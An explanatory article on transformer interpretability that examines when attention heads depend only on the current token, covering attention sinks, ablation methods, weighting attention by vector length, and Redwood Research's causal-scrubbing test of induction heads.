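# Testing whether attention heads in transformers reduce to current-token behaviour

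## What an attention head computes, and what it means to depend only on the current token

An attention head is a component of the transformer, the neural-network design behind most current large language models. A transformer receives a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and at every position outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Training lowers the next-token loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many positions. The loss at a single position is about 0.69 if that probability was 0.5 and about 0.11 if it was 0.9.

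Attention heads let a model use context. Each layer has several, twelve in the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2, and each can carry information from earlier positions to the current one. But a head may instead transform only the token at its own position. It is harder than one would expect to find out which a head does, because it can spread its attention across a whole text and still write something that the current token alone determines. This matters for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks into understandable parts, because explaining a head as gathering evidence from earlier words is wrong if those words don't affect its output. In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether they did for three first-layer heads of a small model.

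### From the residual stream to the head's output

The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. The feedforward part of a layer processes each position independently (*Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures*, 2024), while the attention part works across positions. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) uses the structure of the network to show that data moves between tokens only through the attention pattern.

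The attention pattern of a head is a square matrix A, where the entry A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j. The weights in each row sum to 1, and in a language model A_ij is zero whenever j comes after i.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the head's computation in three steps. Write x_j for the residual stream at position j. The head multiplies each x_j by a matrix W_V to get a value vector v_j. It then mixes the value vectors according to the pattern, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j. Last, it multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O and adds it to the residual stream at position i. Since the matrices W_V and W_O act on each vector separately and A only mixes positions, the steps collapse into one line:

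h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V.

The head's OV map, W_OV, is a fixed linear map that the head applies to whatever it reads. It has low rank, so the head can pass on only part of what is in the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each head can pass on at most 64.

The pattern comes from two further matrices, W_Q and W_K. Position i produces a query, W_Q x_i, and every position j up to i produces a key, W_K x_j. The dot product of query and key, usually scaled by a constant, is the score of j for i. The softmax function exponentiates the scores in a row and divides each exponential by their total, so the row sums to 1.

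In some recent models, a head can put its probability on no token at all. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds a learned score, called a "sink", to each row before the softmax and then discards the probability that the sink receives. The weights on real tokens can therefore sum to less than 1, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains.

Before a vector from the residual stream enters the head, layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their spread and applies learned weights. It acts on each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. From here on, x_j means the vector after normalisation. If the stream entering the first layer holds only token embeddings, one can instead normalise every vector in the embedding table once in advance, as Elhage and colleagues note.

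So earlier outputs can enter a head by three paths. Through the query and key paths, they influence where the head attends, and through the value path, they influence what information it takes from there. Induction heads, a much-studied kind, show how the key path can matter. At a repeated token A, an induction head attends to the token that followed A earlier and predicts it again. In an example from *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023), a tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and an induction head at the second "D" attends to the first "urs". For this to work, the key at "urs" has to carry the information that "D" came before it. In the simplest mechanism, this information comes from a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attends mostly to the position just before the current one. Its output enters the induction head through the key path.

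Because A and W_OV are separate, an experimenter can overwrite one without changing the other. Elhage and colleagues use this to "freeze" attention. They run the model once, save the attention patterns, and run it again using the saved patterns. An experimenter can also insert a pattern the model never produced.

### Identity attention, and two things "current" can mean

Suppose A is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Every position then reads only itself, all terms of the sum but one vanish, and the head's output becomes

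h_i = W_OV x_i.

The head's output is now a linear function of the vector at the current position. It no longer depends on the attention pattern, or on the queries and keys that determine that pattern.

The limits of identity attention are easiest to see in a transformer with one attention layer and no feedforward parts. W_E is the embedding table, and a final matrix W_U turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. With ordinary attention, a head can implement what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. For example, in the sequence "keep … in", it can attend from "in" back to "keep" and raise the score of "mind". With identity attention, the head contributes W_U W_OV W_E, a fixed table with one row of score adjustments for each current token. This table has the same form as W_U W_E, the model's direct path, which skips the heads. Like the direct path, it can only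 affect bigram statistics, which describe how often one token follows another.

In a deeper model the table argument fails, and here two definitions need keeping apart. A head computes a current-token function if its output at position i depends only on which token stands there:

h_i = f(t_i), for every text.

A head computes a current-token function if its output at position i stays the same when the earlier tokens are replaced and t_i is kept. It computes a current-position function if its output depends only on the residual stream at that position, h_i = g(x_i). Identity attention always gives a current-position function, but whether it also gives a current-token function depends on what x_i contains.

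If x_i contains no position information, then in the first layer it is only the embedding of t_i, and the two definitions coincide. This condition holds only in some architectures. GPT-2 adds a position embedding to each token embedding before the first layer, so its residual stream carries position from the start. *Shortformer* (2020) introduced a variant that adds position embeddings to the inputs of queries and keys at each layer, but not to those of the values. The first-layer output is then a weighted sum of token embeddings only, as the survey *Position Information in Transformers* (2021) observes. Elhage and colleagues used a similar mechanism in their small models. Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position and also leaves the values unchanged.

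From the second layer on, x_i also includes what earlier layers added at position i. In "savings bank", a first-layer head may copy information about "savings" to the position of "bank". A second-layer head with perfect identity attention at "bank" moves no information between positions, yet its output can differ between "savings bank" and "river bank". How much the two definitions differ depends on how much information the earlier heads moved from other positions. If every first-layer head computed a current-token function, the definitions would still coincide in the second layer.

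In GPT-2 small, for example, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found that L4H7, a head in the fifth layer (counting from 0), has a nearly diagonal attention pattern. Its value weights also line up with directions that many heads in earlier layers write to. So L4H7 mostly reads from its own position, but the information there may well have come from elsewhere in the text. Its attention pattern makes it a good candidate for a current-position function, but doesn't establish whether it computes a current-token function.

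### Output that depends on the current token without a diagonal pattern

Identity attention in the first layer is sufficient for a current-token function when the values carry no position. Three other arrangements also produce a current-token function, and none of them appears as a diagonal in a plot of the attention pattern.

Start with same-token attention, where a first-layer head spreads its weight over all occurrences of the current token, earlier ones included. Every position j that receives weight holds the same token as position i, so x_j = x_i, and

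h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_i = W_OV x_i,

because the weights sum to 1. The head gathers copies of a vector that it already has. It does not matter how it divides its weight among the copies, or how far back they lie.

A head whose scores depend on content alone cannot always achieve identity attention, in which each position attends only to itself. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that a head without position encoding cannot learn a diagonal pattern, defined as a weight above 1 − ε on the current position for any chosen ε. The counterexample uses repeated tokens. In the first layer, two copies of a token have identical keys, so they get identical scores and equal weights. The paper also shows that a head with position encoding can make its pattern arbitrarily close to diagonal.

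A head can also divide its attention between the current position and the start token, a special token that many models place at the beginning of every text. Let a(x_i) be the weight on the current position, and 1 − a(x_i) the weight on the start. Then

h_i = a(x_i) W_OV x_i + (1 − a(x_i)) W_OV x_start.

The vector x_start is the same in every text, at any depth, because the start position has no earlier positions to attend to. With only two positions to attend to, the softmax sets a(x_i) from the difference between the score of x_i with itself and its score with x_start. In the first layer, without position encoding, the current token determines both scores, so the whole expression is a function of t_i. This function may be nonlinear, because the head can vary a to apply W_OV at full strength to some tokens and hardly at all to others.

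The start token is often an attention sink, a position that receives attention when a head has little else to attend to, and its value vector is often close to zero. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that the head's output then equals the output of ordinary attention over the remaining tokens, multiplied by one minus the sink's weight. If all the remaining attention falls on the current position, the output is a(x_i) W_OV x_i, where a(x_i) is one minus the sink's weight.

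Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, trained a single head on a task of this kind. Given random vectors as input, the head had to output zero for those on one side of a fixed plane and reproduce the others. In the runs they tested, the head learned to send attention from the positions that required a zero output to a sink with a value near zero. The task needs no context, but a map of the head's attention would still show a bright column at the sink, far from the diagonal.

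Relative position encoding complicates the split. Under the rotary method, the score of j for i depends on the content of both positions and on the distance between them, j − i. The score of a position with itself is unaffected because the distance is zero. The distance to the start token, however, grows along the text, so a depends on both the token and its place in the sequence. Such a head still takes in nothing about the other tokens, but strictly it no longer computes a current-token function. The effect may be small if the head relies on the slowest-turning components of its queries and keys. In Barbero and colleagues' account, these rotate by roughly 1/10,000 of a radian per token, or about 0.05 radians over 500 tokens. Absolute position embeddings in the queries and keys can affect a similarly.

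When a head splits its attention between copies of the current token and the start token, its output depends on how many times the current token has appeared so far. This is a dependence on context, though only through that count. Suppose the head gives every copy the same score as the start token. The softmax then puts 1/2 of the weight on the current token if there is one copy, and 3/4 if there are three. The learned sink in GPT-OSS has the same effect, because each additional copy draws weight away from the sink.

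In the remaining case, the head's output is constant. If a head puts all its attention weight on the start token at every position, it writes W_OV x_start everywhere, in every text. A constant is trivially a function of the current token. When the start token's value vector is zero, the head writes nothing, and *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) cites earlier work that calls such a head dormant. Otherwise, the head adds a fixed vector. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes sinks as contributing almost uniformly across positions and inputs, like a bias term. GPT-OSS's learned sink cannot add such a vector because it has no value vector of its own, as *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) points out.

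An attention output must be the same across texts to count as constant. In another experiment, Fesser and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to pick out one token in the input and add a rotated copy of it to every position. The attention layer that performed this task wrote nearly the same vector at every position within a given input. But that vector changed with the input, so each position was receiving information about a token elsewhere. The layer's output on any single text would be indistinguishable from a bias.

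### A worked example

Take the text "[start] X Y X" and a first-layer head whose values carry no position information. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the OV map produce a single number: 2 for X and −1 for Y. At the last X the head puts a weight of 0.5 on each of the two X's and none on the rest. It writes

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

Identity attention would write 1 × 2 = 2. This matches the head's output, even though the diagonal entry of the pattern is only 0.5 and the other half of the attention goes to an earlier position. If that half had gone to Y, the head would have written 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5, so its output would have depended on Y.

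In the second layer, a head with the same pattern can differ from identity attention, because the two X's no longer have the same vector even though they are the same token. Suppose a previous-token head in the first layer has added a vector to each position, which this head's OV map turns into 0 at positions that follow the start token and −1 at positions that follow Y. The first X follows the start token, so it still yields 2. The last X follows Y, so it yields 2 − 1 = 1. With a weight of 0.5 on each, the head writes 1.5, whereas identity attention would write 1.

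Position embeddings in the values cause a similar failure in the first layer. If the start token is at position 0 and the OV map turns each position embedding into 0.1 times its position, the first X now yields 2.1 and the last X yields 2.3. The head writes 2.2.

| Where the head sits | OV output at first X | OV output at last X | Head writes, 0.5 on each X | Identity attention writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
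| First layer, no position in the values | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second layer, after a previous-token head | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| First layer, position in the values | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

The two cases fail in different ways. In the second-layer case, even identity attention gives an output that depends on context. Replacing Y with a token Z that contributes +1 changes that output from 1 to 3. In the case with position embeddings, identity attention gives an output that depends only on the current token and its position. The actual head is slightly further from current-token behaviour because its output also depends on the position of the earlier X. If the text is changed to "[start] Y X X", the head writes 2.25.

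Adding a token part and a position part is an idealisation, because layer normalisation could make the contribution of each depend on the other. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) finds that in a transformer trained on walks over a grid, what one first-layer head writes for each source position is very nearly the sum of a constant, a token code and a position code. The interaction between token and position accounts for less than 0.002% of the variance.

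### Taking a head's output away

To test whether a head's output affects a model's predictions, experimenters ablate it: they replace all or part of the output with something uninformative and measure how much the loss rises. Zero ablation replaces it with zero. This is natural for a head that writes nothing anyway, but it also removes any constant that later layers rely on, and it may give those layers an input unlike any they received in training. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over many texts, which preserves the constant and removes all variation. However, the average can be just as unlike the inputs those layers received in training. A head that writes 2 half the time and −1 the other half has a mean of 0.5, a value it never produces. In resampling ablation, the experimenter runs the model on another, randomly chosen text and inserts the head's output from that text.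 The inserted values are ones the head really produces, with the usual amount of variation, but they are unconnected to the present text. Zero ablation of a head with a constant, nonzero output can raise the loss, while mean and resampling ablation leave that output unchanged. If a head's output depends only on the current token, resampling from an arbitrary text usually changes the output, because the current token there is usually different. Resampling only from texts with the same token at that position leaves the output unchanged.

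## What attention maps show about attention to the current position

Researchers usually look at the attention pattern first, because every ordinary run produces it, while ablation requires running an altered model. An attention map shows the matrix A as a grid, with a row for each position that attends, a column for each position it can attend to, and brighter cells for larger weights. Attention to the current position appears as a bright diagonal.

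### Counting attention in Mistral-7B

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, counted where the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model, attended in 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four Project Gutenberg novels. The count covers 102,400 query positions, half of the total. For each head and query, Oskin sorted the attention into twelve categories according to where it landed. The categories include the query's own token, the previous token, and tokens two to eight back. A few depend on content, such as an earlier occurrence of the current token.

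Oskin calculated attention shares after excluding sinks, defined as the start token, the first 64 positions of the window, newlines, and any token that received more than 5% of the window's attention. Together, the sinks received 60% of all attention. Of the rest, 7.2% went to the query's own token and 8.1% to the previous one. These shares are large for single positions, since the seven positions from two to eight back received 18.1% together, or about 2.6% each. With sinks included, the own token's share is about 3% of all attention.

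Leaving sinks out makes sense when looking for current-token heads, since such a head may put much of its attention on the start token. Oskin also has some evidence that attention on a sink is not reading in the usual sense. In the two layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more harm than removing the head.

Most of the 7.2% comes from many heads that each put a little attention on their own token, rather than from a few dozen clean diagonals. The own token was the largest category for 69 heads, compared with 214 for the previous token and 490 for content words at least 65 tokens back. But most heads spread their attention over several categories. The median head's largest category held only 23% of its non-sink attention, and Oskin classed only one of the 1,024 heads as nearly pure.

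In one test, Oskin took the 16 heads that attend most to their own token, turned them into a rule for guessing the model's next token, and added the rule to a simple forecaster based on word counts. This raised the forecaster's agreement with the model by at most 0.08 percentage points. The small gain doesn't show that attention to the current token is useless, because the rule worked by copying tokens from the positions the heads attended to. A head that transforms its own token gives such a rule nothing to copy, so it would fail this test however much the model relied on it.

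### Sorting heads by what contributes most

Attention weights alone don't show how much each position contributes to a head's output. Position j adds the vector A_ij W_OV x_j, whose length depends on the length of W_OV x_j as well as on the weight A_ij. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the start token and 0.2 on the current token. If W_OV x_j has length 0.1 for the start token and 1 for the current token, the start token adds a vector of length 0.08 and the current token adds one of length 0.2, even though the attention map is brighter at the start token.

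Real attention sinks often have short value vectors. In *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found in five models that the start token's value vector is typically 0.05 to 0.30 times as long as other value vectors in the same head. They therefore sort heads by a score that multiplies attention weight by value-vector length, A_ij‖v_j‖. For each query position, they record whether the highest-scoring position is the query's own position, the start token or something else. The most frequent result becomes the head's label for that text. The head's final label is its most common label across texts, with ties going to "something else".

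Heads whose own position wins are Retrievers. (The name is unfortunate, since "retrieval head" elsewhere means a head that fetches information from far back.) Heads where the start token wins are Mixers, and the remainder are Resets. These are the shares on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages:

| Model | Heads | Retriever (own position) | Mixer (start token) | Reset (other positions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
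| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,024 | 6.5% | 19.9% | 73.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 512 | 11.1% | 60.0% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 6.0% | 41.1% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-2B | 144 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 448 | 17.2% | 50.7% | 32.1% |

No share changed by as much as five percentage points on Wikipedia articles. Retrievers are a minority in every model, but the largest class varies. Mistral-7B has 61 Retrievers, close to Oskin's 69 heads, though the criteria differ and the two counts may not include the same heads.

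Mudarisov and colleagues then applied a leave-one-out measure to the labelled heads. For each head, they add up the contributions of the N positions with the largest weights, then measure how much the length of the sum changes when they subtract either the current token's contribution or the start token's. In LLaMA-2-7B, subtracting the current token's contribution changed the length more than subtracting the start token's for Retrievers, and neither subtraction changed it much for Resets. They don't use this measure to assign the labels. They calculate it from the vectors of an ordinary run, without rerunning the rest of the model with the contribution removed, so it doesn't show whether the predictions would change.

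The labels are a rougher guide to current-token behaviour than the table suggests. The winning position may supply little of the output. If a head puts 0.1 of its attention on its own position and 0.01 on each of 90 others, with value vectors of equal length, its own position always wins and the head is labelled a Retriever, even though that position carries only a tenth of the weight. A Mixer that divides its attention between the start token and its own position may well compute a current-token function. So may a first-layer head with same-token attention, which is labelled a Reset if earlier copies of the token usually outweigh the current one. The share of Retrievers is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of current-token heads.

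### Diagonals in older translation models

Clean diagonals were easier to find in earlier and smaller models. In *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, Mareček and Rosa (2019) trained translation models between English, French and German and inspected their encoders' attention maps by eye, using ten sentences for each of six language pairs. An encoder, the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence, processes the whole sentence at once, so its heads can attend forwards as well as back. Each encoder had six layers of 16 heads.

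At each position, nearly all the heads put most of their attention on a single place, and each head usually kept the same pattern from sentence to sentence. Diagonals, where each position attends to itself, appeared mainly in the first layer. Mareček and Rosa suggested that such heads may pass information about the word pieces up to higher layers. In some heads the diagonal was partial: most positions attended to themselves but a few attended elsewhere, perhaps because only those few had the feature the head responded to. Other diagonals were shifted by one place, so that each position attended to its neighbour. Typically, one or two heads showed same-token attention, spread roughly evenly over every instance of the same word piece.

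They give no count of the diagonals, and ten sentences per language pair is a small sample. The most common pattern, in about two-thirds of heads, was a series of vertical bars where several neighbouring positions attended to the same place. They found no clear pattern in about a fifth of heads, though some of these showed a familiar one at a few positions. Averaging over texts makes diagonals easier to see, because attention to the current position always falls in the same cells, while attention that follows content falls in different cells for each text. This may partly explain why about 90% of the averaged patterns in PAPA, a method that replaces a head's patterns with their average, contained a diagonal.

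Mareček and Rosa also warned against reading their own attention maps too literally. By the time the vector at a position reaches a later layer, it usually includes information from other words, and the feedforward layer after attention may not use a head's output. Two lines of research have since tried to account for such effects when computing the maps.

### Weighting attention by the length of what it carries

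Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed replacing each weight in the map with the length of the vector it scales. The method has three steps. First, transform the vector at each position j as the head would, f(x_j), which is W_OV x_j plus a constant, because the heads they studied add a bias to each value. Next, multiply by the attention weight. Last, take the length of the result:

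‖A_ij f(x_j)‖.

These vectors add up exactly to the head's output. Mudarisov and colleagues use a similar score, but they measure length before applying the output matrix W_O, which can stretch some directions more than others.

The main test used BERT-base, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads that learns by filling in masked words and reads text in both directions. On 992 Wikipedia passages, large weights went to punctuation and BERT's special tokens, above all the separator at the end of each passage. Most of this attention disappeared when it was measured by vector length instead of weight. Among separators, larger weights tended to go with shorter f(x_j) vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but they did not get smaller weights.

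In a follow-up, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, asked how much the whole attention step mixes in context and how much it preserves what was already there. In BERT a layer adds the heads' outputs to the residual stream and then normalises the sum:

new x_i = LN( Σ_h Σ_j A_ij^h f^h(x_j) + x_i ),

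where h runs over the heads and LN is layer normalisation. Dividing by the spread of the sum treats all the terms alike, so the result still splits exactly into one piece per source. The mixing piece M_i collects everything the heads read from other positions. The preserving piece P_i collects what they read from position i itself, together with x_i, which passes along the residual stream without entering any head. The mixing ratio is

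r_i = ‖M_i‖ / (‖M_i‖ + ‖P_i‖).

The answer depends heavily on what goes into it:

| What the ratio takes into account | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, assuming the residual stream counts as much as attention | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, vector lengths and the actual residual stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
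| The same, after layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

RoBERTa is a variant of BERT that was trained differently. The attention map for the version in the bottom row is nearly diagonal, but this may not mean that BERT's attention mostly stays at the current position.

Only the first two rows of the table describe the heads. The current position accounts for 2.9% by attention weight and 14.8% once vector lengths are included, so most of what the heads write still comes from other positions. The large drop further down comes from the residual stream, which would carry x_i forward even if every head wrote zero. The bottom row therefore describes the layer as a whole, and a layer can preserve 80% of what it received even if none of its heads behaves like a current-token head.

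### Value Zeroing

*Value Zeroing*, from *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), measures the effect of a position by taking its contribution away. To score how much position i depends on position j in a given layer, one does the following:

1. Run the model normally and keep the layer's output at position i.
2. Set the value vector of position j to zero in every head of that layer. Leave the queries, the keys and hence the attention weights as they were.
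3. Recompute the layer's output at i, including the residual stream, the normalisation and the feedforward part.
4. Take the cosine distance between the two outputs, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them.

Zeroing only the token's value leaves the head's attention pattern unchanged. Deleting the token from the input would change the queries and keys, and therefore the pattern.

The paper tested the scores on sentences where a single cue word decides a grammatical choice. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", with "do" masked, BERT has to use "pictures" to choose between "do" and "does". Raw attention weights picked out the cue less well than random scores did. Using vector lengths helped, but adding the residual stream and normalisation, as in the 2021 ratio, made the model look incapable of using the cue, though it got 96% of the choices right. Value Zeroing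 found the cue in every layer. Its scores also agreed best with a separate test that blanked out input words and measured the loss of confidence in the right answer, but the rank correlation was weak, at 0.26 for the original model and 0.31 after fine-tuning.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* objects to the low mixing ratio because the residual stream dominates it and because the vector the stream carries is already full of context from earlier layers. That context is why a function of the current position differs from a function of the current token.

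The two results conflict less than the objection implies. The grammatical tests covered only masked positions, where the current token is blank and any information about the right word has to come from context. Kobayashi and colleagues also found more mixing at masked positions, with a ratio of 19–30% for masked tokens in the middle and later layers, compared with 15–20% overall. Neither the cue-word tests nor the ratio isolates a single head, since Value Zeroing as published zeroes the value in all heads at once. Zeroing it in a single head is possible, but would still measure a change in a layer's output rather than a change in loss.

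### What a map leaves open

A bright diagonal in an attention map shows that a head attends strongly to the current position, but not whether the model depends on what the head reads there. The available evidence on that question is mixed.

When Mudarisov and colleagues zeroed heads one at a time, the loss tended to rise more for heads with more attention on the current token, with rank correlations from 0.18 in Mistral-7B to 0.46 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, depending on the text. Part of this correlation may arise because each row of an attention pattern sums to 1. A head that attends more to its own position has less attention left for a sink, and removing heads that attend heavily to a sink often raises the loss only slightly. The most important head they found was a Reset head in the first layer of Gemma-7B, not a Retriever. Removing it raised the loss by 79.78, while removing any other single head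 in that model raised it by no more than 1.68.

*Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition* (He, Zhang and Yan, 2026) tests this more directly by editing the attention output in all layers of two Qwen3 models at once. Setting the diagonal of the attention pattern to zero badly damaged both models, but it also increased the other weights in each row so that they still summed to 1, so the damage can't be attributed to the missing diagonal alone. Two other edits avoid this problem. The first removed the component of each head's weighted sum that lay along the current position's value vector, including the current position's own contribution, and average scores on seven benchmarks fell by 8 to 10 points. The second removed the same direction only from other positions' contributions, and the average fell by 1.5 points in the smaller model and barely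 changed in the larger one. These models therefore relied on what their heads read from the current position.

But a model can also learn to do without attention to the current position. Zhai (2026), in *Exclusive Self Attention*, trained models from scratch with the own-value direction removed from every head's output. They did slightly better than ordinary models, averaging 59.4 against 58.1 over eight tasks at 2.7 billion parameters. A trained model may depend on attention to the current position simply because it was trained with it.

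A head can act as if it attends only to the current position even when its attention map has no diagonal. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) states that if every value vector that receives attention is identical to the current position's own, the output is that vector times W_O, whatever the attention weights are. The paper produces this equality deliberately, using sequences that repeat one token and have no start token, but it is rare in natural text. An approximate version may be common. In an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters, Zhai found that a head's weighted sum of value vectors tends to point in the same direction as the current position's own value vector, increasingly so in later layers. Some of this alignment comes from weight on the diagonal, and the rest comes from other positions with similar value vectors. Maps of weights or lengths can't show that similarity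 because they discard direction. Even where value vectors are similar, they may only share a constant component that carries no information about the current token.

Same-token attention can make all of these measures overstate how much a head depends on context. In the earlier worked example, a first-layer head splits its attention evenly between two X's. The earlier X accounts for half the output by both weight and vector length, and zeroing its value cuts the head's output from 2 to 1. By every measure the head depends strongly on context, yet identity attention would give the same output.

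## Replacing attention with the identity matrix: the induction-head experiment

To test whether a model uses what a head reads from earlier copies of the current token, an experimenter has to change the head's output and measure the loss, because an attention map can't show this. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues ran such a test in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022), on three first-layer heads that attended across whole texts. They computed each head's output under identity attention, where each token attends only to itself, took the remainder of the head's output from an unrelated text, and passed the sum to one part of the next layer. The model predicted almost as well as with the heads unchanged.

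The sum fed into the queries of two induction heads in the next layer. The team wanted to explain how induction heads decide where to attend, and they tried the identity test only after several simpler explanations fell short. Taken in order, those earlier attempts each show a little more of what the first-layer heads contribute.

### The method, the model and the tokens

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, the main write-up of the same work, describes the method, a systematic form of resampling ablation. A researcher states a hypothesis about which pieces of a computation carry the information that matters. Those pieces keep their real input, and everything else in the network takes its value from another, randomly chosen input. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should hardly change.

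Researchers often want to scramble one use of a head's output while leaving its other uses alone. To do this, they redraw the network so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The queries of a second-layer head can then receive a first-layer head's output on one text, while the keys receive the same first-layer head's output on another. If every path is given the same text, the redrawn network computes exactly what the original did.

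Chan and colleagues used a two-layer, attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer and a 256-dimensional residual stream, trained on OpenWebText. They number layers and heads from 0, so head 0.2 is the third head of the first layer. The model used the Shortformer arrangement, which keeps position embeddings out of the values. The analysis below depends on this, because it means every copy of a token gives a first-layer head the same value vector.

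The team found the induction heads by looking at second-layer attention maps for the text "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley". Heads 1.5 and 1.6 attended from a repeated token to the token that had followed it before, and often to the first token of the text when there was nothing to repeat. The team also identified head 0.0 as the previous-token head by eye, though it did not attend only to the previous token. It sometimes attended to the current token when that token was " to", and it put substantial attention on the start token when the current token was " Barcelona".

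They measured the loss only after tokens where induction tends to help. To find these tokens, they compared two ways of predicting that a token B follows a token A. One used bigram statistics alone. The other adjusted the bigram probability by counting, earlier in the same text, the m times that B had followed A and the n times that something else had:

P(B after A) = σ( [log P_bigram(B) + βm] − [log P_bigram(not B) + βn] ),

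where σ is the logistic function, which turns a score into a probability, and β sets how much each earlier occurrence counts. Take β = 2 and a token B with a bigram probability of 1%. If B has followed A twice in the text and nothing else ever has, its probability rises to about 36%. A token A went on the list if the adjusted prediction had a lower average loss than the bigram prediction, by at least a small threshold.

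Chan and colleagues used 300-token sequences from held-out OpenWebText and kept the contexts that ended in a listed token. They selected these contexts regardless of what came next, so the data include cases where induction gives the wrong answer. They wanted these cases because they were also trying to explain how the model decides when to rely on induction.

They paired each context with one other sequence and kept the pairing fixed through all the experiments, which made comparisons less noisy. The original model's loss on these contexts was 0.160. When heads 1.5 and 1.6 ran on the paired sequence and the other second-layer heads ran on the real one, the loss was 0.213. The two induction heads are therefore worth 0.053, and for each hypothesis the team reported the share of this gap that the modified model closed:

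loss recovered = (0.213 − loss of the modified model) / 0.053.

A different baseline would give different percentages for the same losses. On this one, a percentage point is worth about 0.0005 of loss.

### What the induction heads needed from the first layer

In the usual account, summarised by Singh (2024), an induction head relies on what a previous-token head in an earlier layer has copied into the residual stream. Chan and colleagues turned this account into three claims about heads 1.5 and 1.6: the queries need only the token embedding at the current position, the values need only the token embedding at their source position, and the keys need only what the previous-token head read from one position back. To test the claim about values, they gave the value path the real embeddings together with first-layer output from the paired sequence. This recovered 90% of the loss, while the same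 treatment of the queries recovered 51%.

Chan and colleagues applied a stricter test to the keys. Only the previous-token head's reading of the immediately preceding position came from the real text. Its attention pattern, and whatever it read from other positions, came from the paired sequence. This recovered 79%. All three interventions together recovered 35%. Chan and colleagues had asked some of the researchers behind the original induction-head work to predict this figure, and their guesses were roughly right, so the poor result did not surprise them.

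The 51% for queries is the figure that matters here. In this test the query still contained the correct token embedding, and nearly half of the induction heads' benefit disappeared anyway. The queries must use something that the first layer adds at the current position. (Some of the damage may also come from the paired sequence, whose first-layer output describes the wrong token.)

Chan and colleagues suspected that part of what was missing was a transformed version of the current token. First-layer heads often put a substantial share of their attention on their own position, i. Each head adds W_OV x_i, scaled by that attention weight, to the residual stream, which transforms the token in a predictable way. During training, the induction heads could have adapted to this transformed token instead of the bare embedding.

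To test this idea, the team let first-layer output reach the queries and values from the current position only, and the keys from the previous position only. The attention patterns of all first-layer heads came from the paired sequence. If primes mark quantities from that sequence, the queries at position i received from each first-layer head

A′_ii W_OV x_i + Σ_{j<i} A′_ij W_OV x′_j.

The head weights the real token by the attention it gave to its own position in some other text. Over many pairings, this averages to the head's mean weight on its own position, so the hypothesis is in effect about average attention. The hypothesis recovered 76% for queries, 86% for keys, 97% for values and 62% for all three together.

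Adding only the first layer's reading of the current position to the queries removed half of their shortfall. In this model's first layer, reading the current position means reading the current token. The first-layer heads therefore supply the induction heads with a transformed version of the current token, and the induction heads rely on it. The values needed almost nothing else, so the team left their treatment unchanged from this point on.

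An induction head may respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as " D" and "urs" both do when "Dursley" comes up again, and it may ignore some candidates for B. In the next revision, Chan and colleagues therefore let first-layer output carry real information from the current position and the two before it into both queries and keys. The patterns still came from the paired sequence. The figures rose to 87% for queries, 91% for keys and 76% jointly. Of the sets of positions the team tried, this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the gain.

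### Heads that look for copies of the current token

Some of the remaining problems came from heads whose attention pattern varies between texts while their output stays much the same. In one example, head 0.2 attended from the last " Democratic" in a passage to every earlier " Democratic". Head 0.5 did the same, and head 0.1 did so to some extent. In the first layer of this model, this same-token attention gives the same output as identity attention.

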